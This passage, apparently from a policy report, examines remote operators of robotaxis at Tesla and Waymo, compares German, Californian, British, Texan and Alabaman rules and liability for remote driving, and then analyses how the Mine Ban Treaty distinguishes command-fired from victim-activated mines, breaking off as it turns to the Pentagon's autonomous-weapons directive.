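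Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither Austin car was carrying passengers. Each had a safety monitor on board who was in a much better position than the remote operator to see the fence or barricade, but who did not prevent the crash.

The reports don't establish that latency or a poor view caused any of these crashes. Both are plausible, but Tesla has not disclosed its latency, and a driver in the car might also have missed a stump hidden in the grass. Tesla's speed limit kept the impacts small, since a car at 9 mph has about 9% of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph.

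Crash reports cover only crashes, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often remote driving goes wrong. Remote operators were driving in three of Tesla's 22 reported incidents, or about one in seven, which is slightly better evidence. Tesla says its staff take direct control only in rare cases, so they presumably drive far less than a seventh of the miles. If so, the cars crash more often per mile under remote control than at other times. But three crashes is a very small number, and operators take over in awkward places where the software has already failed, which would raise anyone's crash rate.

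Only the Houston report lists the driver as remote. Tesla's other reports either leave that field blank or list somebody in the vehicle. An analyst who relied on that field would have missed both Austin crashes and might have blamed the software for them.

Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote staff played a part. Tesla omitted the question from its letter of 26 March 2026, citing trade secrets, although both Austin crashes had already happened. Waymo also withheld its answer as confidential, five weeks after the school bus incident. Motional reported no such crash or near miss.

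### What a remote person can prevent

At both companies, a remote worker normally gets involved only after a car, or at Tesla a passenger, requests help. Waymo says its agents do not monitor cars for signs that they need intervention, and Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car at will. So neither arrangement protects against a mistake the software does not detect. When the software in Waymo's cars determined in autumn 2025 that they were blocking school buses, a remote agent could have corrected the error only if the cars had requested help.

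Waymo's agents can prevent errors of interpretation, such as a car waiting indefinitely behind an empty bag. But a wrong answer from an agent can make a car do something it would not have done by itself, and a late answer can leave it standing in traffic. Wrong answers that don't cause a collision are also hard to notice afterwards. Austin's school buses had cameras on their stop arms, but most streets have nothing similar.

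Tesla's operators can also rescue a car when its software can't find a way forward. Without that option, someone may have to move the car in person. Body-camera video in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) shows a deputy constable who had to get into an empty Waymo car and drive it out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. A remote driver might have moved it sooner. Waymo's own 2 mph tool might not have helped, because it is meant for getting a stopped car off a fast road and allows only fixed steering angles. But remote driving also adds a risk, since a remote driver can steer a car into a fence, which someone who can only answer questions cannot do directly.

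We can't tell which arrangement is safer. One wrong answer in Austin could be one in a thousand or one in ten million, and Tesla's three crashes could have happened in a hundred remote miles or in many thousands. The companies could settle this fairly easily from their own logs. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and Tesla told him that it logs every remote action.

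## Road laws that separate remote drivers from self-driving systems

Germany has one set of rules for cars that drive themselves and another for cars that a person steers remotely. California recently split one remote job into two, and Britain has passed a law that sets a test for when a car counts as driving itself. All three treat someone who steers a car remotely as its driver. They differ on how to treat people who approve a manoeuvre, or who monitor the car in case they are needed.

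### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which came into force on 28 July 2021, allows cars to drive themselves on public roads in areas the authorities have approved. A slide in the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sums up the approach as "No driver" and "No remote driving". Each car still needs a "technical supervisor", which the ministry presents as a way to comply with the Vienna Convention of 1968, a road traffic treaty written with human drivers in mind.

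The 2021 law works by adding sections to the much older Road Traffic Act. The current text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres. If a van is blocking the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it stops in a minimal risk condition.
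2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.
4. The car's software steers round the van.

When the software can't handle a situation for some other reason, the supervisor may choose the manoeuvre, but the software still carries it out. The car must check the supervisor's choice and reject it if it would endanger people. This turns Waymo's principle that software can reject advice into a legal duty. As with Waymo's approach, the check may not stop an illegal manoeuvre when the path is clear, as it was beside the Austin school bus.

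Most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the car. The supervisor has to switch off the self-driving function when the car indicates the need, assess the car's reports about its condition, and contact the passengers after an emergency stop. The car must be able to drive without permanent monitoring, so nobody has to be watching when it makes a mistake that it doesn't detect. Not requiring constant monitoring is realistic, because people are bad at watching machines that rarely require intervention, but it means the supervisor offers little protection against problems the car doesn't report.

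*Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, the German government's official explanation in English, describes technical supervision inconsistently. It says that technical supervision "steers and drives the vehicle, but not at a distance", and then that all steering comes from the vehicle itself. Only the second statement is consistent with the Act.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, asks for a change to let a company be the technical supervisor. That would suit a control room where ten people share the work, but an individual would still have to look at the camera feed and make each decision. The Act already makes the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, responsible for ensuring that the supervisor's tasks are done.

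### Germany's remote driver

The 2021 rules could not simply be extended to cover remote driving. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), a draft of the later ordinance, explains that they were written for cars driven by a Level 4 system. The ministry wanted remote driving partly to help autonomous cars, for instance by letting a person take over when a car reaches the edge of its approved area.

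The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's final ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), is known as the StVFernLV. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030, though the Road Traffic Act allows one extension of up to five years. Each vehicle needs a federal operating permit and an approved area, and may not exceed 80 km/h.

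Under the ordinance, the remote person is legally the driver for as long as they are controlling the car or ought to be. Somebody who walks away from the desk in the middle of a journey therefore doesn't stop being the driver by leaving. The ordinance sets these conditions for the job:

- **Employment and location.** The driver must be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, and both the driver and the equipment must be in Germany.
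- **Experience.** The driver must be at least 21 and have held an EU, EEA or Swiss licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break.
- **Fitness.** The driver must meet the medical standard for carrying passengers, be able to make out the relevant information on the screen, and not be severely hard of hearing. More than three penalty points rules a person out.
- **Training.** The keeper must teach the driver about latency, video faults, motion sickness from screens, and handovers, among other things.
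- **Conduct.** The driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, must observe the limits on driving hours, and may not transport dangerous goods.

The screen requirement resembles the separate test that Maag and colleagues recommended. The 2024 draft would also have excluded anyone known to suffer from screen-induced motion sickness. The final version only requires training about the condition, which seems a little lenient given that remote drivers work by watching video.

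Before each shift, the remote driver takes a breath test for alcohol. During the drive, equipment at the desk checks that the driver is present and paying attention. An inattentive driver gets a warning, and the car stops if the driver doesn't react. If the driver is absent, the car stops without a warning. The Road Traffic Act's list of duties for technical supervisors contains no similar requirements, which makes sense because a supervisor may have nothing to attend to for an hour.

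Other rules in the ordinance are meant to replace some of what a driver loses by not being in the car. For cars and vans, the forward view must cover at least 210 degrees from side to side. The desk must play sounds from around the vehicle, which the driver can't turn off, and the controls should help the driver feel braking pressure and steering resistance.

GDV, the German insurers' association, saw a risk in making the remote person the responsible driver. If the keeper buys a control desk with a confusing layout and the driver presses the wrong button, the driver may get the blame for the designer's mistake. GDV wanted the ordinance to name established ergonomics standards as a minimum. The technical annex lists many requirements for the desk but doesn't name those standards, so the concern still seems fair.

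### The 0.2-second limit

Germany's latency limit covers the time from the camera capturing an image to the screen displaying it, plus the time a command takes to reach the steering or brakes. The total, which excludes the driver's reaction time, should not exceed 200 ms.

The German limit of 200 ms is strict compared with the driving experiments, since Neumeier found no significant loss of lane keeping at a round-trip delay of roughly 367 ms. The 4G link in the braking example, at 400 ms, would have twice the delay Germany allows.

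A slower link doesn't immediately end the journey. The driver has to slow down until the car travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

permitted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured latency in seconds

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during a latency of 0.2 seconds. To keep that distance from growing, the driver must slow to 40 km/h if the latency rises to 0.25 seconds, and to 25 km/h if it rises to 0.4 seconds. Neumeier's speed recommendations follow much the same idea.

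Under the next clause in the annex, if the latency is still above 0.2 seconds once the car has reached the lower speed, the system calculates a new limit from that speed. Read literally, this means a car with a steady latency of 0.25 seconds would slow from 80 km/h to 64, then 51, 41 and 33, and so on towards walking pace. The ministry's worked example shows only the first step, so it is hard to tell whether the repeated reductions are intentional. They would stop a company from running a permanent service on a poor link. But remote drivers can easily adapt to a constant extra 50 ms, and a car crawling along a main road is also dangerous.

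The desk must show the driver the estimated stopping distance and either the measured latency or its effect on the car's position. It must also signal when the latency passes the limit, so a driver looking at a frozen picture should get a warning. The ordinance requires low error rates and back-up connections but gives no figure for lost data, the problem that bothered the clinicians in the catheter experiment.

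### What German cars do when the link fails

A remotely driven car in Germany must detect by itself when it loses a connection it needs, and then reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. It must choose as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. The remote driver may resume driving only after somebody has found and fixed the cause.

The software that performs this stop doesn't have to meet the legal standard for automated driving. That keeps the equipment affordable, but it leaves unclear how extensively a car must search for a safe place to stop, such as a motorway's hard shoulder. The ordinance does require emergency braking and, on motorways, lane-keeping assistance, both separate from the system that makes the final stop. It doesn't specify how many milliseconds without a signal count as a lost connection.

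Self-driving cars face almost the same rule. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must also put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks, even though its software can still drive and its supervisor may not have been watching. This is presumably because a car shouldn't keep going when it can't ask for help and nobody can switch it off remotely. But a mobile network failure could then stop a whole fleet at once, as a shortage of remote help stopped many of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. German law treats remote driving and self-driving almost alike for this risk, though it otherwise separates them carefully. IMO's code for ships is more flexible, since it lets a ship continue after a failure if it can still operate safely.

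Germany should eventually have better evidence about remote driving, from real roads rather than simulators. Every vehicle's keeper has to pay for, or otherwise arrange, independent research on how remote driving affects traffic and remote drivers, and on whether the ordinance's requirements are appropriate. The final report is due 36 months after a vehicle's registration, so the earliest ones could arrive about two years before the trial ends.

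### California's old "remote operator"

California's older testing rules had only one remote job, that of remote operator. This person held the right class of licence, was not in the driver's seat, engaged and monitored the vehicle, and could talk to anyone inside. They "may also have the ability" to drive it or bring it to a minimal risk condition, so the title applied whether or not an employee could steer the car. The same rules described an autonomous test vehicle as needing continuous supervision by a test driver or remote operator, which poorly describes a robotaxi that needs help only occasionally.

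The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted replacements on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Express Terms*, in the draft from January 2026, sets them out:

| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Remote driver | Performs some or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear |
| Remote assistant | Gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue a trip, and may give it revised goals or tasks, but does not drive |

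These definitions are close to those in SAE's J3016. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had objected to an earlier version because it didn't match the industry's understanding of the two jobs. The DMV agreed and brought both definitions into line with the standard. Using the industry's vocabulary helps engineers and inspectors mean the same thing by "remote driver", but it also brings the standard's problems into the law. A company that describes a tool as advice could escape the remote driver's duties unless the DMV looks at what the tool does.

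Holding a proper licence used to be part of the definition of a remote operator. The draft definition of a remote assistant doesn't mention a licence, so any such requirement has to come from another part of the rules. The draft also has an umbrella term, "remote operations support", that covers remote driving, remote assistance, customer support and dispatching. A duty attached to that term would apply equally to somebody steering a car and somebody telling a passenger where to find a lost phone. The broad term is useful for some rules, such as those protecting all of these systems from hackers, but rules on training or latency need the narrower terms.

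The draft names two modes of operation, and neither covers remote driving. A car is in "autonomous mode" when its automated driving system performs the driving task, and in "conventional mode" when somebody in the driver's seat is driving. The gap probably matters little in practice, because the draft defines a driver as a natural person who drives or is in physical control of an autonomous vehicle outside autonomous mode, and a remote driver fits that definition. But a duty that applied only in one of the two modes would not cover remote driving.

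### Britain's test of who is watching

The Law Commission treated remote driving as separate from self-driving in its 2023 advice to the British government. In the short term, it wanted to ban driving from beyond line of sight with nobody in the vehicle, unless the company had special permission. Later, companies would need a licence. Remote drivers could be prosecuted for their own bad driving like any other driver.

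The Commission also recommended banning remote driving from overseas, because British authorities can do little about a careless driver in another country. This concern is separate from latency. A driver in northern France might have a faster link to a car in Kent than a driver in Glasgow would, but British police would find it much harder to test the driver in France for alcohol.

Under the Commission's proposals, remote drivers would not be criminally responsible for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. The company would instead face regulatory penalties or, in serious cases, prosecution. Victims would receive compensation without having to prove fault. This places responsibility on whoever chose and tested the connection. Some cases would still be hard to decide, such as when a driver notices the picture stuttering for a minute and keeps driving.

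Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act the following year, but it deals with self-driving vehicles and did not create the Commission's licensing scheme for remote driving. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment, rather than a person, is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving.

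Under the British definition, a person who never touches the controls can prevent a car from counting as autonomous. If a company assigns someone to watch a car's cameras all day with a finger on a stop button, the car isn't travelling autonomously while that person is watching. In Germany, a car that can drive without permanent monitoring still counts as autonomous even if somebody monitors it.

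The British approach makes sense because a car that is safe only when somebody is watching it isn't driving itself, and the company shouldn't be able to call the watcher an assistant. But the test depends on what the watcher intends, which is hard to see from outside. A remote assistant who glances at a feed while waiting for calls probably passes, but may not if they start watching closely because a car is about to cross a tramline. Extra watching might therefore prevent the occasional crash but could make a cautious company's legal position less certain.

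When a vehicle qualifies, the Act moves responsibility for its driving to an authorised company. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services before then. Remote driving without a safety driver would still depend on older vehicle rules, which assume the driver is in the vehicle.

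### Texas and Alabama

Under Texas's 2017 statute, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator while the system is engaged, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. The software itself counts as licensed to drive. This differs slightly from the law in US states that make the software the operator, though Texas is often grouped with them. The owner counts as the operator only for deciding whether the car has complied with traffic and vehicle laws, so the rule doesn't settle who pays for an injury.

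The rule works fairly well for robotaxis. The police know that the company owns both the car and the software, and they don't have to find out which of 70 remote agents answered a question. The rule is less clear for a family car, since the family owns the vehicle but may have only a licence to use its software.

The Texas rule applies while the self-driving system is engaged. If a remote employee switches it off and steers, the state's ordinary definition applies, and the operator is the person who drives or physically controls the vehicle. A court would have to decide whether moving a joystick in another city counts as physical control, but it is hard to see who else would be the operator.

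Alabama has dealt with that question more directly. Its 2019 law on automated commercial vehicles provides for a human remote driver, whereas the Texas rule assigns responsibility to an owner. Alabama's approach makes it easier to punish a driver who was looking at their phone, but also easier for a company to let an employee take the blame for its poor connection or confusing screen, the danger the German insurers pointed out.

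### Whether remote staff must be in the country

A 2026 federal proposal would require both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States. Among the companies that answered Senator Markey, it would mainly affect Waymo and its remote assistants, who, according to Waymo, never drive the vehicles.

There is a strong case for requiring remote drivers to be in the same country as the vehicle, because distance usually adds delay and American authorities can't easily test, question or arrest a driver in Manila. Germany has this rule for remote drivers, and the Law Commission recommended one. The parts of the German Act that define the technical supervisor and list the job's duties contain no such rule.

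Latency is a weak reason to restrict where remote assistants work, since they mostly help stationary cars. Enforcement still matters somewhat, because an assistant who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre may have broken the law, and an investigator will want to interview them. Familiarity with local roads matters too, but the country where someone works is a crude measure of it. The Michigan agent in the Austin school bus incident would have met the proposed requirement, but a test on Texan school bus rules would have been more relevant.

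### The cyclist

Suppose an empty robotaxi is stuck behind a delivery van with its nose in a cycle lane. An employee 500 km away gets it moving at about 5 km/h. A cyclist comes up on the inside, the car hits her, and she breaks her wrist.

At that speed, the car travels only 28 cm during the 0.2-second delay that Germany allows, or 56 cm if the delay is twice as long. It travels 1.4 metres during an ordinary human reaction time of one second, so latency alone is unlikely to explain the crash. A blind spot, or an employee who didn't look, is a more likely cause.

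The legal answer depends on whether the employee steered the car or approved a manoeuvre that the software then carried out:

| Where | The employee steered | The employee approved, the software steered |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The employee is the driver | There is no driver; the employee is the technical supervisor |
| California | The employee is the driver | The automated driving system is driving; a police notice goes to the manufacturer |
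| Britain, once the Act is in force | The employee is the driver | The car is autonomous, unless the employee was watching in order to step in |
| Texas | Probably the employee | The owner of the driving system, for traffic law purposes |
| Alabama, for a commercial vehicle | The employee, as remote driver | Depends on whether approving a manoeuvre counts as remote driving |

The cyclist's claim for compensation is simplest in Germany. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that the keeper of a remotely driven car is liable even when not at fault. The same rule applies to the keeper of a self-driving car, so the cyclist can claim from the robotaxi company whether a remote driver or a self-driving system was in control.

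The distinction matters more to the employee. If they steered, German law treats them like any other driver, so they are also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. If they only approved the manoeuvre, they are liable if they did so carelessly, for instance when the cameras didn't show the cycle lane. Insurance should cover the employee in both cases. The ordinance makes cover for the remote driver a condition of registration, and the Library of Congress (2021) notes that keepers of self-driving cars must also insure the technical supervisor's liability.

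The manufacturer may also be liable. A self-driving car is supposed to avoid manoeuvres that would endanger people, so if its sensors detected the cyclist and it set off anyway, the software probably failed to meet a legal requirement. A remotely driven car is not generally required to override its driver, but it must have emergency braking, and a defect in that system could make the manufacturer liable.

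A robotaxi company in Germany couldn't let the employee steer a car remotely just because it was stuck. The car's approval for autonomous driving doesn't cover remote driving, so the company would also need a permit under the ordinance, an approved area and a qualified remote driver. CMS expects companies to combine autonomous and remote driving, with a van's software asking a person to drive for a few seconds past roadworks. In CMS's reading, that person may monitor several vehicles as long as they drive only one at a time. This fits the wording of the ordinance, but there may be nobody free to respond to the other vehicles while that person is steering one.

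In California, an officer who believes the car broke a traffic law in autonomous mode can issue a notice to the manufacturer. If the employee was steering remotely, the car was not in that mode, and the officer treats the employee as an ordinary driver, though one who isn't in the car to show a licence. A civil court could still hold the company responsible in either case, since employers are generally liable for employees' negligence at work. The same is true in Texas and Alabama, where the names in the traffic statutes don't decide the cyclist's claim.

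When the software steers, the answer is least certain in Britain. A conscientious employee would approve the manoeuvre and then watch the car creep forward, ready to stop it. That looks much like monitoring with a view to immediate intervention, so the car may not have been travelling autonomously for those few seconds. If the employee instead went straight to the next call, the car would still count as travelling autonomously. The more careful employee could therefore be more likely to be treated as a driver, which would be unfortunate.

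If the connection failed just before the impact, the employee steering the car has a good defence. In Germany, the car's keeper still pays. Under the Law Commission's proposals, the British company would be responsible for the failure, and the cyclist would not have to prove whose fault it was. Under ordinary American negligence law, she might have to show that the company should have used a better link or made the car stop sooner.

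The cyclist needs the company's records to find out whether a person or software was steering. German law requires keepers of both remotely driven and self-driving cars to store operating data and, on request, to give accident victims the data they need to pursue a claim. For a self-driving car, the data include every command sent from outside and the time of each approved manoeuvre. In the United States, the cyclist may have to sue before she can ask for the logs.

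## Landmines: a treaty that turns on who triggers the weapon

Once a soldier has armed a landmine, it needs no operator. It explodes when somebody steps on it or walks into its tripwire, whether that person is an enemy soldier or a farmer, and it can still do so twenty years later. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans mines that people set off in this way. It does not ban a charge that a soldier watches and fires by hand, even if the two weapons are otherwise identical.

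### The wording of the two agreements

Governments restricted mines in 1980 through Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 1996 they strengthened it as Amended Protocol II but could not agree on a total ban, according to the UN disarmament office's page *CCW Amended Protocol II*. Countries that wanted a ban negotiated their own treaty, which 122 of them signed in December 1997.

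The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* obliges members never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" in a way that injures, incapacitates or kills. The definition doesn't mention command detonation, which is firing on a person's order. A charge that explodes only when a soldier presses a switch falls outside the definition because the victim doesn't set it off.

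The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them all, and defines them as mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The word "primarily" could matter for a weapon that either an operator or a victim can set off, since its maker might argue that it is mainly meant to be fired by hand. Austria read the word more narrowly. Its declaration, recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, said the word was there to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when somebody tampers with it. The 1997 treaty drops "primarily" and exempts those mines separately.

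The protocol covers command-fired weapons as "other devices", which people put in place by hand and which go off manually, by remote control or "automatically after a lapse of time". This puts a charge that a watching soldier fires in the same class as a bomb on a timer. The protocol also uses "remote" to describe delivery. A gun or aircraft scatters a "remotely-delivered" mine from a distance, and a victim then usually sets it off, as with any other mine.

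### One Claymore, two triggers

The American M18A1 Claymore is a curved plastic box on short legs that blasts steel balls in one direction. A soldier can fire it with a hand-held switch connected by wire, or leave it with a tripwire that sets it off when someone walks into it. Many mines of this type come with the parts for both methods, according to Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006).

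| Trigger | Mine Ban Treaty | Amended Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in a soldier's hand | Outside the definition | An "other device", with duties to protect civilians |
| Tripwire | Banned | An anti-personnel mine, allowed with restrictions |
| Timer | Outside the definition | An "other device", with the same duties |

British soldiers guarding a path with a Claymore and a hand switch are complying with the treaty, which Britain has joined. If a sentry replaces the switch with a tripwire, the same Claymore becomes a banned weapon. American soldiers could use the tripwire, because the United States has not joined the treaty. Under the protocol, however, they could leave the Claymore unfenced for at most 72 hours, and only if it was right beside their unit and they monitored the area to keep civilians out.

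Some treaty members have applied the same reasoning to the OZM-72, a Soviet-designed mine that springs about a metre into the air and throws fragments in all directions. Belarus decided to convert more than 200,000 of them to command detonation. Operators would have to watch every side of the mine, while a Claymore is dangerous mainly in front.

### Spider and its automatic mode

In the 2000s the US Army developed Spider, a networked munition intended to replace older anti-personnel mines. A Spider field has up to 63 units, each with up to six small grenade launchers, so one operator with a laptop may control 378 launchers. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* describes how it works:

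1. The operator activates a unit, which throws out six tripwires.
2. Somebody touches a wire, and the unit sends an encrypted signal to the laptop.
3. The operator decides whether to fire.

The original design also had an optional "battle override" mode that skipped the third step, so touching a wire fired the grenades. Switching to this mode turned the tripwire from a sensor into a trigger, with no physical change other than the setting.

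The United States was free to build this, but a treaty member would have had a legal problem even if its soldiers never switched the override on. The treaty bans stockpiling as well as use, and a weapon with a built-in victim-activated mode is arguably "designed" to be exploded by a person. For Claymores, Human Rights Watch recommends permanently removing the means of victim activation. An army can do that by destroying a separate tripwire kit, but it has no such part to destroy when the mode is built into the software.

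The Army abandoned Spider's autonomous mode. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, stated in its report for the 2010 fiscal year that Spider "no longer has the capability to engage targets autonomously". *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)* (Gourley, 2016) quotes the Army's product manager as saying that a person "has to actually press the button".

Removing Spider's automatic mode seems to have gone further than American policy required. Under the 2004 landmine policy, as DOT&E summarises it, the Pentagon had to stop using persistent mines after 2010 and build self-destruction and self-deactivation into their replacements. An automatic mode that shut itself down after a few days might have met those requirements. Removing the mode brought Spider within the terms of the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to assist anyone with banned mines. That presumably made it easier for allies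 in the treaty to fight alongside American units using Spider.

The Army article *Along came a spider* (DVIDS, 2012) claims that Spider complies with the treaty through "positive radio control and positive target identification". Only the radio control matters for the definition, because the treaty has no rule about identifying targets.

Keeping a person in charge also requires equipment that a buried mine doesn't need. DOT&E found Spider effective and lethal, but reported in the 2011 fiscal year that it was difficult to sustain in the field.

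### What a human trigger guarantees

The rule protects civilians best when nobody is operating the weapon. If the radio fails or the army leaves, a command-fired charge doesn't explode when a child walks past. A Spider unit that loses its link can't fire, whereas a remotely driven car is most dangerous when it loses its link. But the unit still contains explosives that somebody might dig up or take apart. As C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) points out, its difference from a landmine therefore also depends on soldiers collecting it afterwards. Amended Protocol II requires clearance of both kinds of weapon.

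That protection matters because most victims are civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that at least 84% of them were civilians. The count includes victims of unexploded shells and other remnants of war, so it overstates how many casualties a mine ban could prevent, even if fully observed.

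The rule guarantees much less when an operator is present. A Spider operator may learn only that something has touched a wire in the dark. It could be an enemy patrol, a fleeing family or a deer. An operator who fires at every alert without looking still decides each time, so the weapon stays outside the treaty's definition, but the operator distinguishes soldiers from civilians no better than a tripwire does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made a decision, based on wrong information on their screen.

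A careless operator is still subject to other rules. Amended Protocol II prohibits directing these devices against civilians and requires "all feasible precautions" to protect them, as the law of war does more generally. But to prove a violation, an investigator would have to establish what the operator saw and could have checked, which is much harder than finding a tripwire.

The treaty also does not require a human decision for every buried explosive. It allows anti-vehicle mines, which can blow up under a tank or a bus with nobody watching, and its definition does not cover timed bombs. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, so it adds no such requirement for American forces.

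Better sensors don't exempt a mine either. If a mine used a camera and software to recognise enemy uniforms, a person's presence would still set it off, so the treaty would presumably ban it even if it made fewer mistakes than a tired sentry. There is still a good case for the strict rule, because outsiders can't easily test a claim about accuracy, and uniforms and front lines change while a mine stays in the ground.

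### Checking a trigger that can be swapped

Members must report their stocks of anti-personnel mines to the UN every year. Human Rights Watch's *Claymore Mines* (2002) urged them to report Claymores as well, but noted that they were not legally required to. Their reports can therefore omit the weapons that are easiest to convert into banned mines.

In 2006, 28 treaty members said they kept Claymore-type or OZM-72 mines, 29 said they had none, and the other 95 had not said. Fifty-one of those 95 had declared that they had no anti-personnel mines, but Human Rights Watch warned that these declarations might not cover mines with two possible triggers.

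Some armies have altered the mine so that it accepts only an electric detonator, while others have destroyed the tripwire assembly and its blasting cap. Altering the mine is the better safeguard, because an unaltered one will still work with a tripwire assembly from somewhere else. Lithuania, Moldova, New Zealand and Sweden described their modifications in their treaty reports.

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can send a request for clarification through the UN, and the other has 28 days to answer. The members can then vote to send up to nine experts, who can stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven days at any one site. The experts must give at least 72 hours' notice, which is plenty of time to take down a tripwire. If they found lawful Claymores and a box of tripwire parts in a warehouse, they would have to work out what the army intended to do with them.

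How a weapon was triggered in the field is also hard to prove. An unexploded Claymore with a wire across the path is strong evidence. After an explosion, the wire may be gone, and a soldier can say that somebody pressed the switch. A networked weapon like Spider could help by logging every command to fire, much as the robotaxi companies log their own commands. But inspectors who found no automatic mode on its laptop would not know whether a later software update might restore it.

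The legal definition covers swapped triggers more reliably than inspections detect them. Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2004) takes the view that a Claymore in victim-activated mode meets the treaty's definition, regardless of what its manufacturer intended. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the negotiators considered improvised mines to be covered already, so a soldier who makes a tripwire from fishing line is still subject to the ban. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* removes most of the doubt in Canadian law by covering any mine "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and Zimbabwe's act uses the same three terms. This wording makes it easier to prosecute someone who swaps the trigger, but it doesn't make them easier to catch.

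### Five countries leave the treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members.

A country that leaves must explain why. All five pointed to worsening security, and all but Finland named Russia in their official explanations, but they emphasised different things:

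- Estonia wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action", according to the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025).
- Latvia argued that anti-personnel mines, combined with other weapons, add capabilities that "cannot be replaced by alternative solutions". The United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) reproduces its notice.
- Lithuania expected mines to slow an invasion and to exert "psychological pressure" on enemy troops. It also noted in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) that Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, although Ukraine belonged to the treaty.
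- Finland wanted to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" and to bring back its anti-personnel mines, as the United Nations' *Finland* (2025) records.
- Poland told the other members in June 2025 that effective disarmament "cannot be one-sided".

None of the governments mentioned command detonation in these explanations. They didn't complain that the line was in the wrong place, that others were secretly swapping triggers or that command-fired weapons had failed. Latvia came closest to mentioning it, since a command-fired munition is one of the obvious "alternative solutions", but it didn't specify in its explanation which alternatives it had considered.

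The decisions to leave the treaty imply that command-fired weapons were not enough. The treaty already allowed these weapons, and all three Baltic states were on the 2006 list of countries that kept Claymore-type or OZM-72 mines. They needed to leave only if they wanted mines that work without an operator.

Staffing and cost are probably part of the reason. An army would need 300 soldiers who do little but watch screens to cover 100 km of front with one operator per kilometre in three shifts. Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for about €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. That is roughly €100 per mine, which leaves little money for a radio and a camera, and even less for an operator's wages.

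Leaving the treaty doesn't end all human supervision of mines. Lithuania said it would remain bound by Amended Protocol II and promised fences, warning signs and monitoring by soldiers. Under the protocol, mines that don't both self-destruct and self-deactivate in time must be kept in a marked, guarded area. The guards keep civilians out but don't decide when each mine explodes. An army is excused from these duties if enemy action forces it out of the area, which is quite likely in an invasion, and the mines stay active after the guards leave.

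A member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

The exits also complicate cooperation within NATO. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), predicts particular difficulty between Finland and Sweden, which work closely together but now have different obligations. Swedish soldiers could still fire a Finnish Claymore with a hand switch, but they couldn't set it up with a tripwire.

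## Autonomous weapons and piloted drones: the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

Under Pentagon policy, a weapon's category depends mainly on who or what selects the target. An armed drone flown by a crew on another continent and a drone that looks for its own targets therefore fall into different categories, although neither has anyone on board. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a similar definition in September 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Jamming makes the distinction harder to maintain, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot just before impact can hit a moving target only if its software takes over.

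### The Pentagon's categories

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses these definitions:

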